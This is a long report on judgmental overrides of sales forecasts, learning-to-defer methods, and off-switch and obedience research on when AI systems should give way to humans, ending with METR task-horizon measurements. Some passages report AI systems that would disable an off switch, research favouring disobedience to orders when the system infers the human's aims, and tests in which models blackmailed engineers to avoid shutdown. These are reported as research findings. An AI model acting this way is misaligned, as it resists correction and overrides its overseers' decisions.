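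The table gives average absolute percentage errors, measured against sales before the simulation added random noise.

| Type of month | Model's forecast unchanged | Free override | Small changes banned | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (25 months) | 19.6 | 22.9 | 24.7 | 22.8 |
| Rumour (7 months) | 22.4 | 26.3 | 33.5 | 25.4 |
| Promotion (9 months) | 30.2 | 22.7 | 28.9 | 23.5 |
| All 41 months | 22.4 | 23.4 | 27.1 | 23.4 |

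The group with the ban did worse than the free group in every type of month. When the software rejected a small change in a rumour month, the students entered a larger one 67% of the time, and 79% of those larger changes failed to improve the forecast. Students who were warned against changing a forecast changed it anyway in more than three quarters of cases.

No group beat the unchanged model over all 41 months, although free overrides helped a great deal in promotion months. Using the free group's forecasts for promotion months and the model's for the rest would have given an average error of 20.8%, lower than any column in the table. In this experiment, allowing overrides only for a particular kind of event would have worked better than limiting their size.

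There seems to be no comparable test of a maximum size. A hard limit of, say, 20% would block large upward changes, which do the most damage, but also large downward ones, which have the best record. Davydenko and colleagues fitted a gentler, curved correction, which in effect keeps a share 1/(1 + *β*|*A*|^*γ*) of each change *A*. Here *A* is measured in multiples of the model's average absolute error for that product, and *β* and *γ* have separate values for upward and downward changes. If *β* is 0.5 and *γ* is 1, a change of 1 keeps 67% of its size and a change of 4 keeps 33%. With these values, no change can move the forecast by more than twice that average error.

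### Rules about how much of a change to use

The best-known formula, "50% model, 50% manager", comes from *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990). In five business forecasting tasks, a combination of model and manager always did better than either alone. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two did. This was a 16% gain, which implies a rise from about 56% to 65%.

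Fildes and colleagues point out that the averaging rule was meant for independent forecasts. A planner who has seen the model's figure usually starts from it, so averaging the two halves the planner's change. That helps if the planner overreacts, but makes the forecast worse if the change was already too small.

Half is still a sensible weight for a company that knows nothing about its planners. When the best weight is the adjustment slope *b*, using a weight *w* adds (*w* − *b*)² × E[*A*²] to the mean squared error. If the slope is between 0 and 1, a weight of one half adds at most a quarter of E[*A*²]. A weight of 1 adds all of E[*A*²] if the slope is 0, and so does a weight of 0 if the slope is 1.

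With enough records, a company can fit the weights instead. Fildes and colleagues used roughly the first 80% of their data to estimate weights for the model's forecast and the planner's change, separately for each company and for upward and downward changes. They compared several rules on the rest. The table gives median absolute percentage errors.

| Changes | No override | Free override | Half of each change | Fitted weights | Smallest half of changes removed |
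|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 21.0 | 21.7 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 19.2 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Retailer, upward | 26.1 | 41.8 | 31.1 | 21.1 | 35.6 |
| Retailer, downward | 28.0 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 11.8 | 21.3 |

Fitted weights were by far the best rule at the retailer, where planners' upward changes were so poor that applying even half of each one made forecasts less accurate. At the manufacturers, halving planners' changes did slightly better than fitted weights, though its advantage on downward changes came from only one of the three companies. Removing small changes was never the best rule.

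The paper's mean errors also favour fitted weights, but some of its means for halving can't be right if they cover the same cases as the other means. For the manufacturers' downward changes, the mean error is 52.6% for the model, 29.8% for the planner and 49.3% for halving, which averages the two forecasts. On the same cases, the mean absolute error of that average can't exceed 41.2%, the midpoint of the model's and planner's errors. Fildes and colleagues probably left out different extreme cases for each rule.

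Any of these formulas may change what planners enter. Fildes and colleagues warn that automatic corrections could discourage planners or lead them to distort their figures. A planner who wants to add 10 and knows the company will halve it can enter 20. At the next review the slope will have halved, so the company cuts the weight to a quarter, and the planner enters 40. One defence is to judge planners on the accuracy of the figures they enter, before any correction.

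Forbidding overrides saves time and reduces error. Goodwin and colleagues cite a drug company that spent about 80 person-hours a month in meetings to adjust its forecasts. The adjustments improved only 51.3% of the forecasts, and half of the improvements were smaller than 0.37%. Australia's weather service nearly bans overrides for days three to seven, except in serious weather. But a company that stops collecting planners' figures can't find out whether those figures have become useful again. It can keep collecting them for a sample of products without using them, although planners may put less effort into figures that won't be used.

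### A procedure

A company could set the weight for each horizon as follows.

1. Save the model's forecast, the planner's figure and the reason for every product and horizon before the outcome is known, with the date and the version of the model. Include the forecasts that the planner left alone.
2. When the outcome arrives, calculate the model error and the adjustment, and divide both by the model's typical error for that product and horizon.
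3. For each horizon, estimate the adjustment slope (the sum of the adjustments times their model errors, divided by the sum of the squared adjustments), with a plausible range of about two standard errors either way.
4. Give changes full weight if the whole range is above 3/4, no weight if it is all below 1/4, and half weight otherwise. (Half weight beats the other two whenever the slope is between 1/4 and 3/4.)
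5. Repeat the estimate on a fixed schedule, and whenever the model, the planner or the bonus scheme changes.

This invented example uses two years of monthly records for 20 products whose errors are unrelated. The model's mean squared error is 100 at every horizon, and the average squared adjustment is 50.

| Months ahead | Independent outcomes | Slope | Plausible range | Effect of full weight | Effect of half weight |
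|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.00 | −40 | −32.5 |
| 6 | 80 | 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.75 | +5 | −10 |
| 12 | 40 | 0.10 | −0.35 to 0.55 | +40 | +7.5 |

The planner gets full weight for next month and half weight six months ahead. At twelve months, the records are enough to rule out full weight but not to choose between half and none. The procedure defaults to half weight, though the best single estimate is that this does slight harm.

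Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) warn in *Phorecaster 365* that sales can fall short of demand when a product runs out. Suppose the model forecasts 110, the planner raises it to 150, and the company stocks only 105. Sales can't exceed 105, so the planner's change will look like a mistake even if customers wanted 150. The company should mark such months and leave them out of the slope, or estimate the lost sales separately.

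### Two twelve-month outcomes in two years

Two years of monthly records for one product contain 24 outcomes for forecasts one month ahead and 13 for forecasts twelve months ahead. At most two of those 13 have twelve-month periods that don't overlap each other.

How much the overlap matters depends on the sales and on the planner. If sales don't tend to return to an average level, and the planner makes the same change every month, the company can learn no more about the slope from the 13 outcomes than from two independent ones. If sales keep half of each month's departure from their average, it can learn as much as from about five. The overlap matters little if the planner's changes are unrelated from month to month, but planners tend to repeat themselves, as the Organon experts did.

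In the earlier example with a slope of 0.4, even 25 independent outcomes left the estimate too uncertain to use. With two outcomes, its standard error rises to about 0.65, so the estimate could easily fall below zero or above one. Collecting 25 independent twelve-month outcomes for one product would take 25 years, and hardly any planner or model stays in place that long.

So a company can't base far-horizon rights on track record alone, but the promotion months in the Sydney experiment suggest that it can base them partly on the reason for the change. A patent expiry or a signed contract has a date that anyone can check, and the planner can explain why the model's data don't include it. A reason like "the market feels strong" has no date to check and doesn't identify anything missing from the data. Twelve months ahead, a company might give half weight or more to changes based on checkable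 events, and no weight to changes based on vague impressions until it has evidence for them.

The company can also check some changes to long-horizon forecasts early. If a planner raised next March's forecast because a competitor was leaving, the company will know by summer whether the competitor has left. That shows whether the planner's information was good, though not whether the change was the right size.

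### Pooling, and the cases people choose

Pooling many products is the obvious way to get more outcomes, but related products add less than they seem to. Suppose 100 products have model errors with a correlation of 0.3 with one another, and the planner's changes have a correlation of 0.5. The number of independent cases at any one date is then about

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 6.3.

Most of that loss comes from a planner raising many forecasts at once because of a single view about the market. If the planner had a separate reason for each product, the changes would be nearly uncorrelated, and all 100 products would count.

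Pooling also assumes that the slope is the same everywhere. Fildes and colleagues tested whether planners' biases were the same across companies and rejected that hypothesis. They also rejected it for two product groups at the same retailer.

A compromise is to move each planner's slope part of the way towards the group's. If *s* is the standard error of the planner's own slope and *τ* is the standard deviation of true slopes among planners, the planner's slope should get a weight of *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²), with the rest going to the group's. Suppose a planner's twelve-month slope is 0.9 with a standard error of 0.4, the group's is 0.4, and *τ* is 0.2. The planner's slope gets a weight of 0.2, so the company should use a slope of 0.5. As outcomes accumulate, *s* falls and the planner's own slope gets more weight. The same method can pull an uncertain slope at month twelve towards those at months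 nine to eleven. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend something similar for combining models, because separate weights for each horizon are unstable when estimated from few outcomes.

A planner's record also depends on which forecasts the planner chose to change. At the retailer, the software's median error was 13.5% on the forecasts that staff left alone, well below its error on those they changed. Comparing the staff's errors on changed forecasts with the software's errors on unchanged ones would be unfair to the staff, because they changed the harder forecasts. The slope avoids this problem by comparing the planner and the model on the same forecasts. Unchanged forecasts don't affect it, since an adjustment of zero adds nothing to either sum.

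But the slope applies only to the kinds of cases the planner picked. Suppose a planner changes 5% of forecasts, with a slope of 0.9, and a manager then tells the planner to review every forecast. The planner probably knows much less about the other 95%, so the slope will fall.

### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers have developed a way to choose the cases automatically. In *learning to defer*, training produces both a model and a rule for passing some cases to a person. Call the information about a case *x*, the outcome *y*, the model's prediction *h*(*x*) and the person's prediction *m*. The rule *r*(*x*) is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model keeps it. With a loss function ℓ for errors and a cost *c* for the person's time, the aim is to minimise

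E[(1 − *r*(*x*)) ℓ(*h*(*x*), *y*) + *r*(*x*) (ℓ(*m*, *y*) + *c*)].

The person may know things that aren't in *x*. The rule can't use those facts, but it can learn in which cases people tend to have them.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a training method for classification, where each prediction is either right or wrong. If the person's time is not counted, the best rule is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's top answer. The number of errors is hard to minimise directly, so the method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the network for scoring the correct answer highly and, whenever the person was right, for scoring "defer" highly too.

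If the model's top answer is right with probability 0.7 and the person is right with probability 0.8, then after ideal training the top answer scores 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 and "defer" scores 0.8/1.8 = 0.44, so the case goes to the person. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their method leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough network.

It is simpler to train the model alone, estimate separately how often the person is right, and compare the two, but Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to fit every case. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and a straight line can separate the classes only in the smaller group. A line trained to fit both groups fits neither well. With joint training, the line can fit the smaller group while the expert handles the larger one. Similarly, a simple sales model might do better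 on established products if it didn't also have to fit the new ones that a planner will handle.

*Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) extends the method to numerical forecasts and to several experts, each with a separate fee. The one-stage version trains the model and the rule together. The two-stage version keeps an existing model and trains only the rule, which suits a company that buys its forecasting software.

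With squared error, the rule has a simple meaning in terms of adjustments. Passing a forecast to the planner changes the expected squared error by E[*A*²](1 − 2*b*), where both *b* and E[*A*²] now refer to cases like this one. After adding the fee, deferring is worthwhile only if

*b* > 1/2 + *c* / (2E[*A*²]).

If the fee is 20, the slope must exceed 0.6 when the typical squared adjustment is 100, and 0.9 when it is 25. The rule therefore rarely calls for consulting a planner who would make only a small change, which saves time without giving the planner a threshold to evade. The facts in *x* can include the horizon, the product's age and whether a promotion is due.

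This kind of rule uses either the model's forecast or the person's. That is often unavoidable for a yes-or-no decision, but it makes a sales forecast less accurate than it could be. With a slope of 0.6 and no fee, deferring fully to the person cuts the mean squared error by 0.2 × E[*A*²], while applying 60% of the person's change cuts it by 0.36 × E[*A*²].

### When the person or the model changes

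A deferral rule learned from last year's cases assumes that the person and the model are as good as they were then. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. A standard rule doesn't account for such changes, so Mou and colleagues added the time and the expert's recent record to the rule. They tested it on image classification with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real annotators. For an annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply partway through, the system was right 90.4% of the time with the standard rule and 93.7% with the new one. For the other two annotators, the gains were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points.

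Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of each expert's accuracy over a session. Withholding all information about the expert's recent results reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. That information mattered more when an expert departed from the usual pattern, which is also when a planning department would most need it. Someone can look up an image's correct label at once, but a planner's record on twelve-month forecasts is always at least a year old.

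The system can also measure the expert's performance only on the cases it passes to them. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check, which serves the same purpose as collecting planners' figures without using them.

*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same shortage of feedback in forecasting. Its system either issues its own forecast or pays a fee for an expert's, and it sees only the expert forecast it pays for. It first trains on an archive of every expert's past forecasts to learn how they move together and how this changes between periods. It can then use one expert's forecast to help predict what the others would have forecast. If two experts' disagreements with a reference forecast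 have a correlation of 0.8, seeing one removes 64% of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about the other.

The method had a lower total of squared error and fees than all eight alternatives on each of the three data sets. On the Jena data, where consulting an expert carried no fee, its total was 9.6% below that of the best alternative. When Montreuil and colleagues raised the fee there from 0 to 6.4, the method went from always consulting an expert to never consulting one.

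These results don't yet extend to planners' forecasts for distant months. The experts were simple statistical models, which aren't affected by fatigue or financial incentives. Each outcome was also known before the next decision, which isn't true of a planner's twelve-month forecasts. The archive is the part of the method that carries over best, because a company that has saved all its planners' figures already has one.

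If the company replaces the model, it can't rely on the old slopes or the old deferral rule, because the new model may already include information the planner used to add. The company can make a first estimate by running the new model on past dates. Suppose the old model forecast 110, the planner entered 119 and sales were 125. The planner's adjustment of +9 removed most of the model's error of +15. If the new model would have forecast 122, its error would be +3, and entering 119 would be an adjustment of −3, in the wrong direction. A planner who had seen 122 might well have entered a different number, so the company should use these estimates only until it has estimates from planners' adjustments to the new model's forecasts.

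The rerun must also use only the data available on each past date. As Kazemzadeh and Naderi note, a forecast dated March can't use an invoice corrected in May. General-purpose forecasting models pose a harder problem, since their training data may include the sales they are supposed to predict.

At long horizons, the company will often have to set the weights again before it learns whether the last ones were right. Until it knows, giving half weight to changes with a checkable reason is a reasonable default.

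## When should an AI system give way to a human who disagrees?

A planner who disagrees with a forecasting program can type over its number, but an AI agent that orders stock based on its own forecast could go ahead with an order even if a manager disagrees. Its designers have to decide whether it should give way, and comparing the manager's accuracy with the agent's only partly answers that question.

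### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. An AI system is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. Its aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what *U* is, while the human knows. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
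- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields *U*, or switches the system off, which yields 0.

Suppose the action is a large order, worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the system waits for a human who never makes a mistake, the good orders go through and the bad ones don't, so the average is 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. Even if the system were very confident, with a 0.99 chance of a good outcome, waiting would raise the average from 9.7 to 9.9.

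Waiting helps because the human's choice carries information about *U*. Shutting the system down at random half the time would stop the same share of good orders as bad ones, and the average would fall from 1 to 0.5.

Real people fall somewhere between the faultless human and the lightning. If the human misjudges an order with probability *q*, whether it is good or bad, waiting yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *q*) − 0.3 × 20 × *q* = 7 − 13*q*.

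This value is more than 1 as long as *q* is below 6/13, or about 46%. The system should therefore wait even for a fairly poor judge if asking doesn't reduce the value. If the time lost to each question reduces it by 2, the limit on *q* falls to 4/13, or about 31%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, the human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. With *β* at 10, the human blocks the good order 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 12% of the time, and waiting yields 4.4. The formula is a reasonable description of carelessness, but it fits long-range forecasts less well because people get those wrong mainly for lack of information, however much is at stake.

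A system can also be right not to give way to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The car can be nearly certain that it should drive there safely, and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

### What a longer horizon changes

Call the chance of a good outcome *p*, the gain from a good outcome *G* and the loss from a bad one *L*. Waiting is better than acting alone when

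*q* < (1 − *p*)*L* / [*pG* + (1 − *p*)*L*].

When the action is more doubtful, this limit is higher and the system should tolerate more human error. A longer horizon usually makes the outcome more doubtful, which favours waiting, but it also tends to make the human's judgment worse. In these invented cases, *G* is 10 and *L* is 20.

| Case | Chance of a good outcome | Human's error rate | Acting alone | Waiting |
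|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next month | 0.9 | 10% | 7 | 7.9 |
| Next year, human somewhat worse | 0.7 | 30% | 1 | 3.1 |
| Next year, human much worse | 0.7 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

Forecasting next year instead of next month can more than double the benefit of waiting or turn it into a loss. The earnings forecasts described earlier are closer to the last row, because analysts' accuracy fell faster than the models'.

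More doubt raises the limit only until *p* falls to 2/3. Below that, the system would do better to switch itself off, which yields 0, than to act alone, so waiting has to yield more than 0. At *p* = 0.6, waiting yields 6 − 14*q*, and the limit falls to 43%. With these payoffs, the limit never exceeds 50%, the error rate of a coin toss.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar result for a system whose estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Its incentive to wait is

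*σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, *π*′ is the rate at which that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the human reverses what the system would have done. A long horizon increases *σ*². But if people can barely tell good actions from bad ones that far ahead, *π*′ is close to zero, so the extra uncertainty gives the system little reason to ask them.

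Designers could make a system more willing to wait by making it less sure of its estimates. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the system was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and artificial doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because a system that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. Too little doubt is more dangerous, because it could lead a system to prevent people from turning it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a system that learns a person's preferences from their signals may disable its own off switch if the person is not fully rational and the system ignores the uncertainty in what it has learned.

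### What obedience costs

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so the system has no chance to learn from the human's choices. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two systems that receive a long series of orders. One follows every order, while the other uses the orders to estimate what the human wants and acts on that estimate, even when it conflicts with the latest order.

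If the human sometimes gives bad orders and the system understands people correctly, a system that estimates the human's aims can always do better than one that only obeys, but it must sometimes disobey to do so. Worse orders increase its eventual gain but slow its learning, because they are poorer evidence of what the human wants.

The advantage can disappear when the system's model of human aims is incomplete. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which people cared about ten features of each action. A system whose model left out some of those features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features was much safer. The system then obeyed more than it needed to at first, but eventually gained as much as one with the right features.

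Suppose a purchasing agent has learned that a hospital's manager wants to avoid leftover stock. The agent forecasts demand of 110 packs of a drug, but the manager orders 150 because running out would endanger patients. The agent doesn't know that the manager wants this safety margin, so it treats the order as a mistake and buys 110. Like Meehl's formula, the agent lacks a decisive fact, but here the fact is about what the manager wants rather than what will happen.

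Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The system obeys its first ten orders and checks whether any aims in its model of the human could explain each one. If too many orders can't be explained, it treats the model as incomplete and continues to obey. This improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't. The safeguard should be especially useful for decisions about the distant future, because it depends only on the orders and doesn't require waiting for the outcomes.

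Milli and colleagues conclude that AI systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now they should "err on the side of obedience". The case for disobedience depends on the system having an accurate model of human aims, and designers can't yet be sure that it does.

### When each side knows something different

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer has an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

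| Computer | Running old code | Running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. The code is worth −1 on average on an old system, so the person refuses, and +2 on average on a new one, so the person agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running old code without asking and checking with the person only about new code. The person then knows that any question is about new code, and agrees only if the computer has a new system. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So the best plan can involve acting without asking the person, even when the person reasons perfectly and both sides want the same thing. Dividing the cases this way resembles learning to defer.

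An assistant that could tell the person which code it had would have no reason to bypass them. The person would agree only when the code matched the computer, which gives an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it knows, it can leave every decision to the human without losing anything. Likewise, a human who can tell the AI everything they know can leave the decisions to the AI.

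Partial improvements in what the person knows or how much the assistant can communicate can lead the assistant to ask the person less often, though. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask a person who knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person learns the full number, the assistant's best plan is to run one kind of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which allowing the assistant one more message takes it from always asking to almost never asking.

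A company that wants its agent to defer should therefore make sure the agent can explain what its forecast is based on. Such explanations should also improve the human's decisions, as they did in the experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues.

### Reasons that do not depend on who is more accurate

So far, the system has decided whether to wait using its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. Suppose it estimates the chance of a good outcome at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.7. It then calculates that it should wait only for someone who errs less than 2% of the time. It acts without waiting for a manager who errs 10% of the time, and earns 1 on average instead of 5.7. A rule that lets a system act alone whenever it is confident therefore fails when the system is overconfident, which is when people most need to correct it. For next-month forecasts, a company can at least compare the system's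 confidence with its record. For forecasts a year or more ahead, there are too few outcomes to do this well.

Being able to undo an action reduces the need for human approval. If the company can cancel a bad order and lose 2 instead of 20, acting alone yields 6.4, and waiting for the manager is worthwhile only if the manager errs less than 8% of the time. Approval matters most for actions that nobody can undo, which aren't always those with the longest horizons. Organon's experts could revise a twelve-month forecast eleven times before the month arrived, but a company that used the same forecast to justify building a factory couldn't undo the construction.

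People may also disagree about what outcomes are worth. Two members of a parole board can agree that a prisoner has a 20% chance of reoffending and still disagree about releasing him, and a more accurate forecast won't resolve their disagreement. Voters may reasonably reject a flood barrier that a model recommends, but their objection is no reason to change the model's forecast of the tide.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies similar reasoning to AI systems in general. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It wants them to follow instructions even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, treats human control as an aim in itself. On that view, people should keep the right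 to override even a system that is always more accurate, and accept any loss of accuracy that results. It is harder to say how much loss would be too much.

Accountability is another reason for an AI system to give way. If a bank refuses a loan, a court can question the manager who made the decision, and the bank can discipline or dismiss the manager. Neither can do that with software. But holding the manager responsible is fair only if the manager had the information, time and authority to decide differently.

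Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that human oversight doesn't reliably prevent harm from government algorithms. He says requiring it can make matters worse, because it gives agencies a false sense of security, so they adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid responsibility for the results.

The off-switch example shows how this could happen. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 0.6, and the system loses 2 per decision when it acts alone but would gain 6 per decision with a faultless reviewer. An agency that counts on such a reviewer will adopt the system, but if the reviewer approves everything, the agency will lose 2 per decision. Reviewers are likely to approve everything if they have as little time per case as the forecasters at the retailer Fildes and Goodwin studied.

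Green's objection is strongest when an agency uses human oversight to justify adopting a system that would otherwise be unacceptable. It is weaker when people are given the right to override a system that already works well on its own. An agency can also measure how well its reviewers perform, for instance by slipping in cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

### Stopping an action or substituting another

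The human in the off-switch game can stop the system but can't enter a different order, which limits the damage from a mistake. Stopping a good order forgoes a gain of 10, whereas a manager who orders ten times too much stock could lose far more. A person also needs to know less to stop an order than to replace it, because people can often see that something is wrong without knowing what would be right. A company can therefore let many people stop an order but let only those with a good record enter a different one.

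Stopping an AI system is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Someone who halts an automatic order for insulin may leave a pharmacy without any. The buyers in the first car-parts experiment could only veto the software's decisions, yet they reduced profit overall. Stopping a forecast may not be possible, because the factory needs some number. A planner who rejects the model's forecast of 110 has to enter another figure or use a simple rule, such as repeating last month's sales.

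The distinction between replacing a forecast and declining to act on it is most useful at long horizons, where people may forecast worse than the model but the model's record is too short to trust. A company's directors may be no better than the model at estimating demand in three years, so they shouldn't replace its forecast with their own. They can still wait for more evidence before building a factory based on that forecast.

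### What the law and AI developers require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act gives people both kinds of right over "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, decide not to use the system, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The article addresses part of Green's concern by requiring that overseers can understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. But being aware of the bias may not be enough to overcome it, and the article doesn't specify when an override is justified.

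These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm VdA, the rules for AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* includes human oversight among the postponed duties. Its examples are recruitment tools and credit scoring for the listed uses, and medical devices for products. An ordinary sales forecast is in neither category, but a credit score is a forecast of whether someone will repay a loan, often over several years.

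AI developers' published guidelines ask for more deference than the off-switch game does. In the game, a system should ignore a human whose judgment is bad enough. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out evading shutdown as a goal and makes no exception for humans with poor judgment. It allows a model to politely object to a request that seems against the user's interests, but the model should respect the user's final decision.

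For long tasks, the 2025 version requires the user and the model to agree on what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must ask the user. The model may not exceed these limits even if doing so seems best for the user. The agreement must also set a time after which the model stops work until the user confirms a new agreement, which limits how long the model can act without human review.

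OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that under a new section, models should support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and point out any decisions they disagree with. The revision also allows a model to consider what the user would want after more thought and raise points the user has overlooked, but the model shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz thinks the revised document is still sound overall, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

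Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for its Claude models, generally favors good judgment over strict rules, but it is much firmer on oversight. For the time being, Anthropic wants Claude to give human oversight priority over its broader ethical principles, and not to undermine that oversight even when confident in its own reasoning, because Claude's values may have flaws that Claude can't detect. Tests give this concern some support. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models from across the industry sometimes took extreme actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

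These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, which isn't always how the models do behave. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its document that its models did not yet fully follow it.

Suppose an agent forecasts sales of 110 and a manager with the authority to decide wants to order 150. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the agent should explain why it expects 110 and then, if the manager still wants 150, order 150. It should keep its forecast at 110, because the company needs both figures to find out later whether the override helped.

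## Do the findings carry over to AI agents on long tasks?

The research on forecasts offers some guidance on when a manager should step in on an AI agent's work, but "horizon" means something different for agents. A manager overseeing an agent that places one order has a single decision to approve, while an agent that builds a stock-control program makes hundreds of decisions, and the manager could step in at any of them.

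An agent's task time horizon measures how long the work would take a person, not how long it takes to learn the outcome, and one can be long while the other is short. A model can take a second to forecast sales ten years ahead, and nobody can check the forecast until then. An agent may write a program that would take a person a week, and someone can test it the same day.

### How METR measures task horizons

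METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses mainly tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, skilled professionals attempt the work first, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, *T*. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

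chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*T*/*H*)^*β*)

Here *H* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and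 that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

"A week" is a rough figure. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The times people take on the tasks are uncertain too. The larger task set that METR (2026) introduced that month had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 40-hour week, that gives a range of 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time is more certain, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

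Horizons on everyday work appear to be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which he extrapolated from models' scores on a general capability index. His ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

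Naam thinks the benchmark charts are badly misleading, but much of the gap comes from measuring different things. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can score, while a researcher's request may be vague or impossible. METR's own results are also much weaker on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

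### A constant rate of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional *H*:

chance of success = 2^(−*T*/*H*)

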